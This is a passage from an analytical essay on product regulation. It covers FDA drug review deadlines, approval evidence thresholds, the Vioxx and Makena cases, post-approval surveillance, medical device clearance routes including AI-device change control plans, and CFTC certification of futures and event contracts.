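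The deadlines also had a drawback. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those two months had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and about 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning.

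One explanation is that reviewers rushed. Another is that difficult applications take longer and so pile up near the deadline, but the comparison group included drugs that had overrun their deadlines, which should have been at least as difficult. Haste is therefore the more plausible explanation, though withdrawals are rare and the estimate of 5.5 is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the underlying data in a letter to the journal.

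Both studies could be right. The law may have saved many lives on average while its deadlines led to the approval of some doubtful drugs. In that case, hiring more reviewers would be a better remedy than returning to 33-month reviews.

### How many false approvals to accept

The speed of a review is separate from how strong the evidence has to be. In a conventional trial, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking effective by luck. Regulators generally apply this threshold whether the disease is mild or fatal. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate what the threshold would be if it depended on the harm from approving a useless drug and the harm from rejecting an effective one.

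Let *α* be the chance that a useless drug passes and *β* the chance that an effective one fails. If half of all candidate drugs work, the average harm per patient after the trial is

½(*c*₁*α* + *c*₂*β*)

Here *c*₁ is the harm from the side effects of a useless drug, and *c*₂ is the harm from going without an effective one. Both are measured on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo sets *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug, based on national data about harm from medical treatment. It estimates *c*₂ from the deaths and disability each disease causes among people who have it. The model also counts harm during the trial, since some participants take a useless drug and a larger trial makes everyone else wait longer for an effective one.

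A regulator who wanted to minimise the total harm would choose these trials:

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Patients in each arm | Useless drugs that pass | Effective drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
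| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

To see why the thresholds differ so much, suppose companies test 100 useless and 100 effective drugs for pancreatic cancer in trials of the size in the table. With the usual 2.5 percent threshold, two or three useless drugs pass and 19 effective ones fail. With a 27.9 percent threshold, 28 useless drugs pass but only one effective drug fails. Weighting each mistake by its harm gives a total of 13.8 for the usual threshold and 2.8 for the looser one. For prostate cancer, the looser threshold would lead to about 11 times as much harm as the 1.2 percent threshold in the table.

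The principle is sound, but the figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of all candidates work. If only one in ten worked, the usual threshold would cause slightly less harm than the looser one, even for pancreatic cancer in the same trial. The model also uses the same side effects for every drug and leaves out what patients and insurers would spend on useless treatments.

### What companies do before they apply

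A more serious problem is that the model treats the supply of drugs as fixed, although companies decide what to test partly based on the threshold. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and a company suspects that its drug is useless. If the threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, the trial is worth running only if approval would bring in more than $4 billion, but if the chance is 27.9 percent, about $360 million is enough. A looser threshold would therefore attract worse candidates, and a strict threshold does better when candidates are worse.

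Many of the weak drugs that the approval requirement keeps off the market are never submitted to the FDA for approval, because companies that face a high standard of proof abandon them earlier. Companies also have little chance to hide a bad trial. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, the FDA registers each molecule before human testing starts and sees the results at roughly the same time as the company, though less precisely.

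Patents give a drug company more reason to behave well with regulators it will deal with again. Because patents expire, a company usually makes more from its newest drugs than from its old ones, so even a very profitable company depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the FDA can improve a drug's chances of approval and shorten the wait. A company that misleads reviewers about one drug puts its next one at risk, and that threat may deter it more than a fine would. The threat should be weaker for a start-up with a single product, which may never apply again.

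The FDA can use this influence because it knows what to ask for. Carpenter and Ezell note, for example, that many drugs strain the liver and that researchers have well-tested ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. They doubt regulators could yet specify tests this well for frontier AI.

### One trial instead of two

In February 2026 Prasad, the head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Makary, the agency's commissioner, announced that the new default requirement for drug approval would be one pivotal trial with supporting evidence. That evidence could include laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from similar drugs. The FDA can still demand a second trial if, for instance, the drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial has a weakness.

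AJMC, a managed-care journal, observed that the change mostly affects drugs for common diseases, because companies were already winning approval for most cancer drugs with one trial. Narayan and colleagues found that the average number of trials supporting a new drug fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, when 69.4 percent of new drugs relied on a single trial.

A useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial, but only about a 0.06 percent chance of passing two. By the severity calculation, the two-trial rule was far too strict, because the lowest threshold Montazerhodjat and Lo found for any of their 25 diseases was 1.1 percent, about 18 times the two-trial figure. Requiring two trials also rejects more good drugs. If an effective drug has a 90 percent chance of passing each trial, it has a 19 percent chance of failing at least one.

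This is a good argument for the change, but it addresses only the risk that a trial misleads by chance. A second trial can also expose a mistake or bias in the first, especially if different researchers run it. Prasad and Makary reply that several badly designed trials can all mislead, and that reviewers can examine a single trial more closely. The second point holds if reviewers do so. Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*.

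The FDA has not adopted thresholds that vary with severity. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The first design method in the draft still calibrates the trial to the conventional false-positive rate, which *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) describes as somewhat disappointing.

The FDA is also trying to speed up the start of human testing. In June 2026 it told companies that some had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first trial requires, and that sending only the necessary data could save six to 12 months. In September it launched a pilot programme that pairs companies with research institutions, as Wu (2026) reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*.

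The one-trial default reduces the evidence that companies need before they can sell a drug, while starting trials sooner does not. Prasad and Makary say that the FDA is introducing the default alongside an effort to collect better data on all drugs and devices after approval. Finding bad drugs will therefore depend more on surveillance.

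## Drug safety after approval: Vioxx and its aftermath

The best-known failure of drug surveillance involved Vioxx, a painkiller that the drug company Merck began selling in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, about 80 million people had taken it. The FDA had a strong warning of that risk about a year after approving the drug. Most of the delay in withdrawing it came after that warning, while Merck and the FDA disagreed about what the evidence meant.

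### From approval to withdrawal

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers. Vioxx (rofecoxib) mainly blocks COX-2. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in the trials before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

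Trials of that size could easily have missed the problem. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the arthritis trials in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004). The typical comparison group had about 1.5 heart attacks for every 1,000 patients followed for a year. At that rate, 5,000 patients would have about seven heart attacks in a year, and a drug that doubled the risk would add only seven more. Several of the early trials lasted just six weeks.

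After approval, Merck ran a larger trial called VIGOR to confirm that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, because patients without pain relief would have suffered and dropped out. Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000. About 0.5 percent of the patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen.

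Either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which had some basis, since naproxen makes blood less likely to clot. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. When Jüni and colleagues combined 11 observational studies of naproxen, they found a reduction of only 14 percent. The studies Merck had funded found larger benefits than the others.

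The FDA and Merck negotiated a new label from February 2001 until April 2002, each rejecting many of the other's proposals. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*, Kweder said that the agency had no power to tell a company "This is how your label has to look" once a drug was on sale. The new label described the VIGOR results and advised against long-term use of the high dose. It also cited a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients that had found no extra risk after 14 months. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham, an FDA safety researcher, said that the label left the heart risk out of the "Warnings" section and had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

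The evidence that ended sales came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps from returning. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 2,586 patients took either a standard dose or a placebo. The Vioxx group had 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events, or 1.50 per 100 patient-years, compared with 26, or 0.78 per 100 patient-years, in the placebo group. Because the comparison was with a placebo, nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen. The trial's safety board stopped it, and Merck announced the withdrawal on 30 September 2004. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that the discovery came "only by happenstance", in a trial about colon polyps.

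Bresalier and colleagues found that the two groups began to differ only after 18 months. But the data in the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), were compatible with a risk that began early and lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug. If so, the harm continued after the drug was withdrawn, whereas the basic model of Henry and colleagues assumes that withdrawal ends the harm at once.

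### Estimates of the harm

Estimates for the United States range from 28,000 to 160,000 cases. The best-known one appears in a study by Graham and researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). It starts from the 107 million prescriptions that American pharmacies filled, of which 17.6 percent were for the high dose. Let *T* be the total patient-years of use and *b* the rate of serious heart disease without Vioxx. The two Merck trials suggested that the standard dose doubled the risk of a heart attack and the high dose multiplied it by five. The number of extra cases is then roughly

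*T* × *b* × (0.824 × 1 + 0.176 × 4)

The expression in brackets is about 1.53. Earlier studies of similar patients put *b* between 7.9 and 12.4 per 1,000 patient-years. With about 7.3 million patient-years of use, the formula gives approximately the published range of 88,000 to 140,000.

The high dose accounts for almost half of those cases but fewer than one in five prescriptions. The fivefold risk assumed for that dose comes from VIGOR, so the estimate is too high if naproxen gave even modest protection. The lowest figure, nearly 28,000, comes from the Kaiser study's own data, and Graham told the Senate it was "extremely conservative". The highest, 160,000, is Topol's and includes strokes.

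The number of deaths is much less certain. Graham thought that 30 to 40 percent of the 88,000 to 139,000 people in the estimate he gave the Senate had probably died. But in APPROVe, which was too small to measure deaths well, overall mortality was similar in the two groups.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, suggest that there could have been 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. They multiply APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users. The estimate is probably much too high, because the trial's patients took Vioxx for more than two years on average, whereas patients in the Kaiser study who had a heart attack while on the drug had been taking it for less than four months on average.

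### Why it took so long

Vioxx had been on sale for 13 months when the FDA received the VIGOR results, and it stayed on sale for another 51. Hardly anyone had good reason to suspect the drug before then. Afterward, the people able to act had a warning but did not agree that it was real, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

Jüni and colleagues argue that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier. The trials available by the end of 2000 included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and their pooled results suggested that Vioxx multiplied the risk by 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33), so chance was an unlikely explanation. But much of this evidence came from comparisons with naproxen. The placebo comparisons in the full analysis gave a relative risk of 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12, too wide to prove either safety or harm. The pooled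 results strongly supported a prominent warning and an urgent trial, but they supported immediate withdrawal less strongly.

Merck had placebo data that outsiders could not examine. According to the medical news site MDedge, Joseph Ross and colleagues later found that six trials, with 36 percent of the patients in placebo-controlled studies before APPROVe, had become known only through lawsuits. With those trials included, the increased risk had reached borderline statistical significance by June 2001. The published account of VIGOR also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*. The editors of the journal that published it, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), did not draw attention to the inaccuracies until December 2005, when they questioned some of the paper's conclusions in *Expression of Concern*.

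In 2001 the FDA began working with Kaiser on the study that Graham led, which took nearly three years. The researchers identified 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among 1.4 million users of anti-inflammatory drugs and compared them with similar patients who had not fallen ill. The odds of heart disease were 1.59 times as high on Vioxx as on its main competitor, Celebrex, and 3.58 times as high on high-dose Vioxx. The second figure was imprecise because only ten of the cases had been taking that dose.

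When Graham wanted to present the results in August 2004, his superiors objected to his conclusion that nobody should take the high dose. He told the Senate that they threatened to keep him from presenting unless he changed it. Kweder said that colleagues had raised scientific questions and that Graham revised his conclusion voluntarily. Also in August 2004, the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis.

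Graham blamed the way the FDA divided the work. His Office of Drug Safety could study a drug but not act against it. It had to persuade the Office of New Drugs to act, but that office had approved the drug and would have to admit a mistake. Graham was a party to the dispute, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar frustration. California Healthline's *FDA Postmarket Rx Safety Surveillance Insufficient, GAO Finds* reports that safety officials sometimes felt their recommendations fell into a "black hole".

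### Voluntary reports and health records

Voluntary reports did little to reveal that Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, because heart attacks are common among older people. Suppose a doctor had 50 patients taking the drug for a year, and one in 100 would have had a heart attack anyway. If Vioxx doubled that risk, the doctor would expect one heart attack instead of half of one, a difference nobody could notice in a single practice. Even when doctors suspect a drug, they often don't report it. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported.

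Reports also don't show how many people take the drug. Fifty reports could mean a serious danger if 1,000 people take it, or nothing unusual if ten million do. Analysts partly get around this by checking whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for others. But publicity can distort those shares. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues found in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018) that the World Health Organization's database gave a clear signal for Vioxx only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93 percent of the 2,422 heart attacks in those reports had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards.

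Patadia and colleagues then searched medical records covering 30 million people in four European countries. In the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as frequent among patients taking Vioxx as among those not taking it. The method did not correct for other differences between the groups, and getting recent records might have taken another six to 12 months. Their search for voluntary reports used only three narrow diagnostic terms, so it may exaggerate how late the voluntary system was.

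Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records and better controls. One of their methods compares each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with that patient's earlier use, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as sex. This method could have detected the risk two years after launch, a year sooner than a comparison between patients. The two methods gave different estimates of the increase in risk over the whole period, 83 and 18 percent. Both had an advantage because researchers already knew which drug and illness to examine.

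The FDA began building Sentinel, its system for searching such records, in 2008. Insurers and health systems keep their own data but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same program, which might count new users of two drugs and how many later went to hospital with bleeding. They run it and return the totals. The FDA therefore learns how many people took each drug as well as how many had the problem, without collecting everyone's records in one place.

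Sentinel helped the FDA assess dabigatran, a blood thinner the agency had approved in 2010. Doctors soon filed far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for the older drug warfarin. But in 2012 a pilot version of Sentinel showed that bleeding in the gut and brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as frequent among new warfarin users as among new dabigatran users. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin caused bleeding and probably saw little reason to report it. The FDA left dabigatran on the market. Graham later led a more careful study of 134,000 Medicare patients, which found fewer brain bleeds and deaths with dabigatran but, unlike the pilot, more bleeding in the gut.

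The FDA could not tell from billing records whether olmesartan, a blood-pressure drug, was causing severe diarrhoea and weight loss months or years after patients started it. The condition had no billing code of its own, so the agency searched for coeliac disease, which looks similar. That code was unreliable, and few patients had taken the drug for long enough. The FDA added a warning in 2013 largely because of 23 serious voluntary reports. All 23 patients improved after they stopped taking olmesartan, and ten fell ill again when they restarted it. Voluntary reports work best for unusual reactions like this one, while billing records are better for detecting an increase in a common illness.

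### Safety problems and unfinished studies

Problems after approval are common, although few are as serious as those with Vioxx. In a 2017 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked safety withdrawals, new black-box warnings and FDA safety alerts for all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the products (32 percent) had at least one of these, and the first typically came 4.2 years after approval. Doctors therefore prescribed about a third of new drugs for years without an important piece of safety information. Only three products left the market, and most of the others presumably remained worth using, so the 32 percent is not a rate of wrongful release.

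The FDA often asks companies to look for such problems in follow-up studies. Companies completed only about a quarter of the studies the FDA requested as a condition of approval between 1991 and 2003, according to GAO findings reported by California Healthline. The FDA had little power to make companies carry out these studies. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) suggested that Congress expand that power, and in 2007 Congress allowed the FDA to require studies when safety concerns arose after approval.

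The same law let the FDA order changes to a drug's safety label. A company now has 30 days to propose new wording or object, and discussions normally last no more than another 30. The agency can then issue an order within 15 days, and the company has another 15 to comply. The process should take about three months, whereas the "intense negotiation" over Vioxx that Gilhooley (2007) describes in *Vioxx’s History and the Need for Better Procedures and Better Testing* took 14.

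The new powers did not get most studies done on time. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg examined the drugs approved in 2008, the first full year under the new law, and found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments. Steven Woloshin and colleagues found that, by late 2015, companies had completed just over half of 614 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010 but had not started about a fifth. These completion rates cover different kinds of study and different waiting periods, so they are only weak evidence of a trend.

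A company has little commercial reason to finish a follow-up study quickly, because the study costs money and may reveal a reason to restrict the drug. The FDA can fine a company that misses its deadlines, but the 2007 law capped total fines at $10 million per proceeding. Merck sold $2.5 billion of Vioxx in 2003, so the maximum fine would have equalled about a day and a half of sales.

### Accelerated approval and Makena

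Unfinished studies matter most when the original approval depended on them. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 largely with AIDS drugs in mind, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease before proving that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The company only has to show an effect, such as a smaller tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict that benefit. In return, it must run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails. Patients get a promising treatment years earlier but accept a greater risk that it does not work.

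The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, on these terms in February 2011. In a trial of 463 women, the drug had reduced the share of births before 37 weeks from 55 to 37 percent. The FDA accepted this as a likely sign of healthier babies and required a larger trial to confirm it.

Approval made that trial harder to run. American women who could get Makena from their doctor had little reason to risk receiving a placebo, and about three-quarters of the 1,708 participants came from other countries. In the results, released in March 2019, 11 percent of women taking Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those on placebo, and babies in the Makena group were no healthier. The company argued that the participants had been at lower risk than the American women who needed the drug. This was reasonable to investigate, but the company was relying on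 the trial's recruitment problems to keep selling a drug with no proven benefit.

The FDA's advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal in October 2019. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to one for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after the failed trial and 12 years after the drug went on sale.

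Makena's trial was finished, but in September 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reported that 104 applications with accelerated approval still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial was past its original completion date. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials. Insurers were paying for these drugs before the companies had produced the required evidence, though some of the drugs may work well and trials for rare diseases can be slow for good reasons.

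In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and required companies to report their progress every 180 days. If a company fails to pursue its trial diligently or the trial finds no benefit, the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure that replaces the formal hearing with a written appeal and a meeting. Under draft guidance from January 2025, a trial generally counts as under way only once it has begun enrolling patients. Starting early makes recruitment easier, because patients cannot yet get the drug from their own doctor. It also lets the FDA insist on the trial while the company still needs permission to sell the drug.

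## Two relaxations of approval: medical devices and futures contracts

Even under accelerated approval, a company has to persuade the FDA before it can sell a drug. For most medical devices, the maker only has to show that a new product resembles an old one, and for the simplest devices it doesn't have to show even that. Since 2000, American futures exchanges have been able to list a new contract one business day after notifying their regulator. Both fields rely heavily on correcting mistakes after release.

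### Similarity instead of proof

Congress extended the FDA's oversight to medical devices in 1976. The agency groups devices into types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and assigns each type to one of three risk classes. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, sets out the usual requirements and what they cost:

| Class | Risk | Usual requirement | Average cost to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
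| I | Low | Registration of the facility | No estimate |
| II | Moderate | 510(k) clearance | $24 million |
| III | High | Premarket approval | $75 million |

The cost estimates come from a survey of 204 firms, most of them young, so they may not fit established manufacturers.

Under premarket approval, as with drug approval, the maker has to provide evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. The FDA has 180 days to decide but generally takes longer, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices Are Dependent on the FDA*. The 510(k) route generally requires no trial. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called a predicate.

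This makes sense for a surgical clamp in a new size. But the new device can then serve as the predicate for another one, and small differences add up. The tenth device in a chain may have little in common with the first, and there may never have been a clinical trial of any of them.

Metal-on-metal hips are the best-known failure of this route. Most artificial hips have a plastic lining between the ball and the cup. In the 2000s several companies sold hips with a metal ball in a metal cup, which they expected to last longer in active patients. In some patients the surfaces shed particles of cobalt and chromium that destroyed the surrounding muscle and bone. In 2005 the FDA cleared one of these hips, the ASR XL from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, without a clinical trial. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced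 its predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the earliest were metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often.

DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. The joint registry for England and Wales, which tracks hip replacements and repeat operations, showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The FDA had let the hip's cup through on the lighter route. DePuy had also sought premarket approval, the stricter route, for a version that used the same cup but was designed for a different operation, hip resurfacing. The FDA turned that version down in 2009, partly because of the metal in patients' blood, as Barry Meier reported in *The New York Times* in 2012.

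Metal-on-metal hips were officially Class III devices, but the law let makers of older types of Class III device use the 510(k) route until the FDA required full applications. For some types, the agency took decades to require them. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that the FDA cleared 228 of the 342 Class III submissions it received through this route from 2003 to 2007. The FDA did not require full applications for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

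### Recalls by route

Recall statistics seem to conflict on which route is safer. According to the same review, 80 of the 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved products with 510(k) clearance. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices and found that 97 percent of those recalled had 510(k) clearance. But devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of those with 510(k) clearance and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recalls.

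Both findings can be true because 510(k) devices are far more numerous. The FDA examines pacemakers more closely than thermometers because a faulty pacemaker is more likely to kill its owner, so the higher rate doesn't mean that premarket approval makes devices worse. A fair comparison would send the same device through both routes, as nearly happened with DePuy's cup.

Most 510(k) devices are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.2 percent of 3,194 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 were recalled, and 0.3 percent had a recall in the most serious category. These figures include only devices whose faults somebody found and acted on.

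### What happened when the FDA lowered the class

Rogers avoids part of this problem by following device types whose requirements changed. The main analysis covers 12 types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and 56 that it moved from Class II to Class I. For each, Rogers chose similar types that stayed in their class, and compared how patents, new products and reports of serious harm changed in the two groups. The groups had followed similar trends over the previous decade, which makes it more plausible that the reclassification caused the later differences.

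Moving devices from Class III to Class II increased patents and new device submissions by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the comparison group, and other inventors cited the new patents more often. The number of firms submitting their first device rose by 600 percent, but only from about one a decade to seven. Firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions most, by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced. This fits the complaint that approval protects companies that already know how to get it.

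The move from Class II to Class I had smaller and less certain effects on patents. The price of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32 percent, but this estimate covers only 15 types and relies on a language model to match devices to procedures. When Rogers used matches made by human experts, the fall was about 13 percent.

Relaxing device regulation from Class III to Class II produced no consistent, statistically significant change in serious adverse events, though Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, called the results in an earlier version mixed and somewhat noisy. With 12 device types, the study could easily miss a real increase. After the move from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to the comparison groups. Deaths also seemed to fall, but from only about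 0.2 a year per device type.

Rogers found that devices tended to become safer after reclassification if their type had been in use long enough. The break-even age was about 30 years for moving from Class III to Class II and about 63 years for moving from Class II to Class I. More than 80 percent of current Class III types are already more than 30 years old, and Rogers considers many of them candidates for lighter review.

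This is reasonable as an average but would be a poor rule for individual cases. Surgeons were implanting metal-on-metal hips in the 1960s, so the type was about 40 years old when DePuy's version reached the American market. A new design can fail in ways its predecessors did not, and some of the earlier metal-on-metal hips had failed too.

### Approval as a shield from lawsuits

Rogers attributes the improvement in safety mainly to the makers becoming easier to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst during surgery, the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. The FDA had weighed the catheter's risks and benefits and required Medtronic to make it as approved, so a jury that found the design defective would in effect be requiring a different one.

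Full approval can therefore remove the lawsuits that Shavell would combine with a safety rule. If the FDA misses a defect, injured patients may have nobody to sue, and the maker has less reason to go beyond what the agency required. Clearance by similarity gives makers much weaker protection from lawsuits. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of American claims over the ASR hip.

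According to Rogers, many Class II devices also had substantial protection from lawsuits in the 1990s and lost it when they moved to Class I. If lawsuits made the devices safer, the effect should be strongest among large firms, because a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying. Rogers found that large firms did improve safety more, while among small firms the share of injury claims that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. In 2015, the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost this protection, and safety did not change.

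These tests make the explanation plausible, but the timing doesn't fit it well. The main reclassification from Class II to Class I came in 1998. In 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Supreme Court had held that 510(k) clearance did not block a claim of defective design, because the FDA had checked the device for similarity rather than safety. If the protection from lawsuits was already weakening by 1998, reclassification can't explain the whole improvement. Rogers's proposal of compulsory liability insurance for small firms would still be useful, since an insurer that has to pay for injuries has a reason to check the product.

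### Approving future updates in advance

Software poses a different problem for device approval, because the maker may want to change it every few months. For devices that use AI, the FDA lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks the maker to describe the planned changes, how it will test and introduce each one, and what risks they could create. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without a new application.

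Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke. Its plan might let the company retrain the model on images from new scanners if the new version detects at least as many strokes in a fixed set of test scans as the old one and raises no more false alarms. Extending the software from adults to children would fall outside that plan and could require another submission.

The August 2025 version of the guidance covers devices on both the 510(k) and premarket approval routes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that a maker has to implement each change exactly as authorised. The FDA still authorises devices before release, but each decision covers a range of future versions instead of a single product. This works only if the company can predict its changes and specify a test that would reveal a bad one.

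So far, most makers of AI devices do not use these plans, according to a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers call this a "missed opportunity". The potential market is large, since the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service count quoted by IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor.

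### Futures contracts and the one-day rule

A futures contract fixes a price now for a sale that will take place later. A farmer can use one to lock in the price of next season's wheat. From 1974 until 2000, an exchange needed permission from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to list each new kind of contract. The exchange had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest and that it had an economic purpose, such as helping businesses protect themselves against price changes.

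The exchanges disliked the test. In 1982 the head of the Minneapolis Grain Exchange told Congress that the process was "very costly and time consuming". The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) says that the commission never prohibited a futures contract for lack of an economic purpose. The commission approved contracts on share indices, consumer prices, catastrophe insurance and the temperature in Atlanta.

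The CFTC takes this record as evidence that the test had little relevance. The current commission favours a narrow public interest test, so this conclusion supports its position. As with drugs, the absence of refusals is also weak evidence, because an exchange that expected a refusal would not have applied.

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 made approval optional. An exchange can now list a contract as early as one business day after certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law. An exchange that wants the certainty of approval can still ask for it, and the CFTC then normally has 45 days to decide.

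Stopping a certified contract is harder than refusing an application. The CFTC can suspend the listing, but only while it pursues a case for false certification or a petition to change the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement action, for example if the contract would be easy to manipulate. In either case, officials have to identify a problem and act on it.

A one-day review can work when officials are already paying attention. In June 2026 the CFTC asked for public comment on round-the-clock trading in futures, including crude oil. On 8 July, while the consultation was still open, the exchange operator CME certified a round-the-clock crude oil contract that it could have listed on 10 July, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Blocks CME's 24/7 Trading for Crude Oil Futures* (2026). The CFTC stayed it on 9 July. Argus Media notes that such stays are rare. CME had also announced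 its plans a month earlier, so officials had weeks to study the contract, and a day is hardly enough time to understand one they haven't seen before.

### When contracts outrun review

Event contracts put the one-day rule under far more pressure. These contracts typically pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if a specified event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents for a $1 contract implies traders think the event has about a 60 percent chance of happening. Exchanges that specialise in these contracts are called prediction markets.

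In 2010, Congress gave the CFTC the additional power to ban event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The commission has 90 days to decide once a review begins. It has used this power only twice, against political contracts in 2012 and 2023. The second ban stopped the exchange Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued and won in September 2024, and trading began a month before that year's elections. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of administration, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

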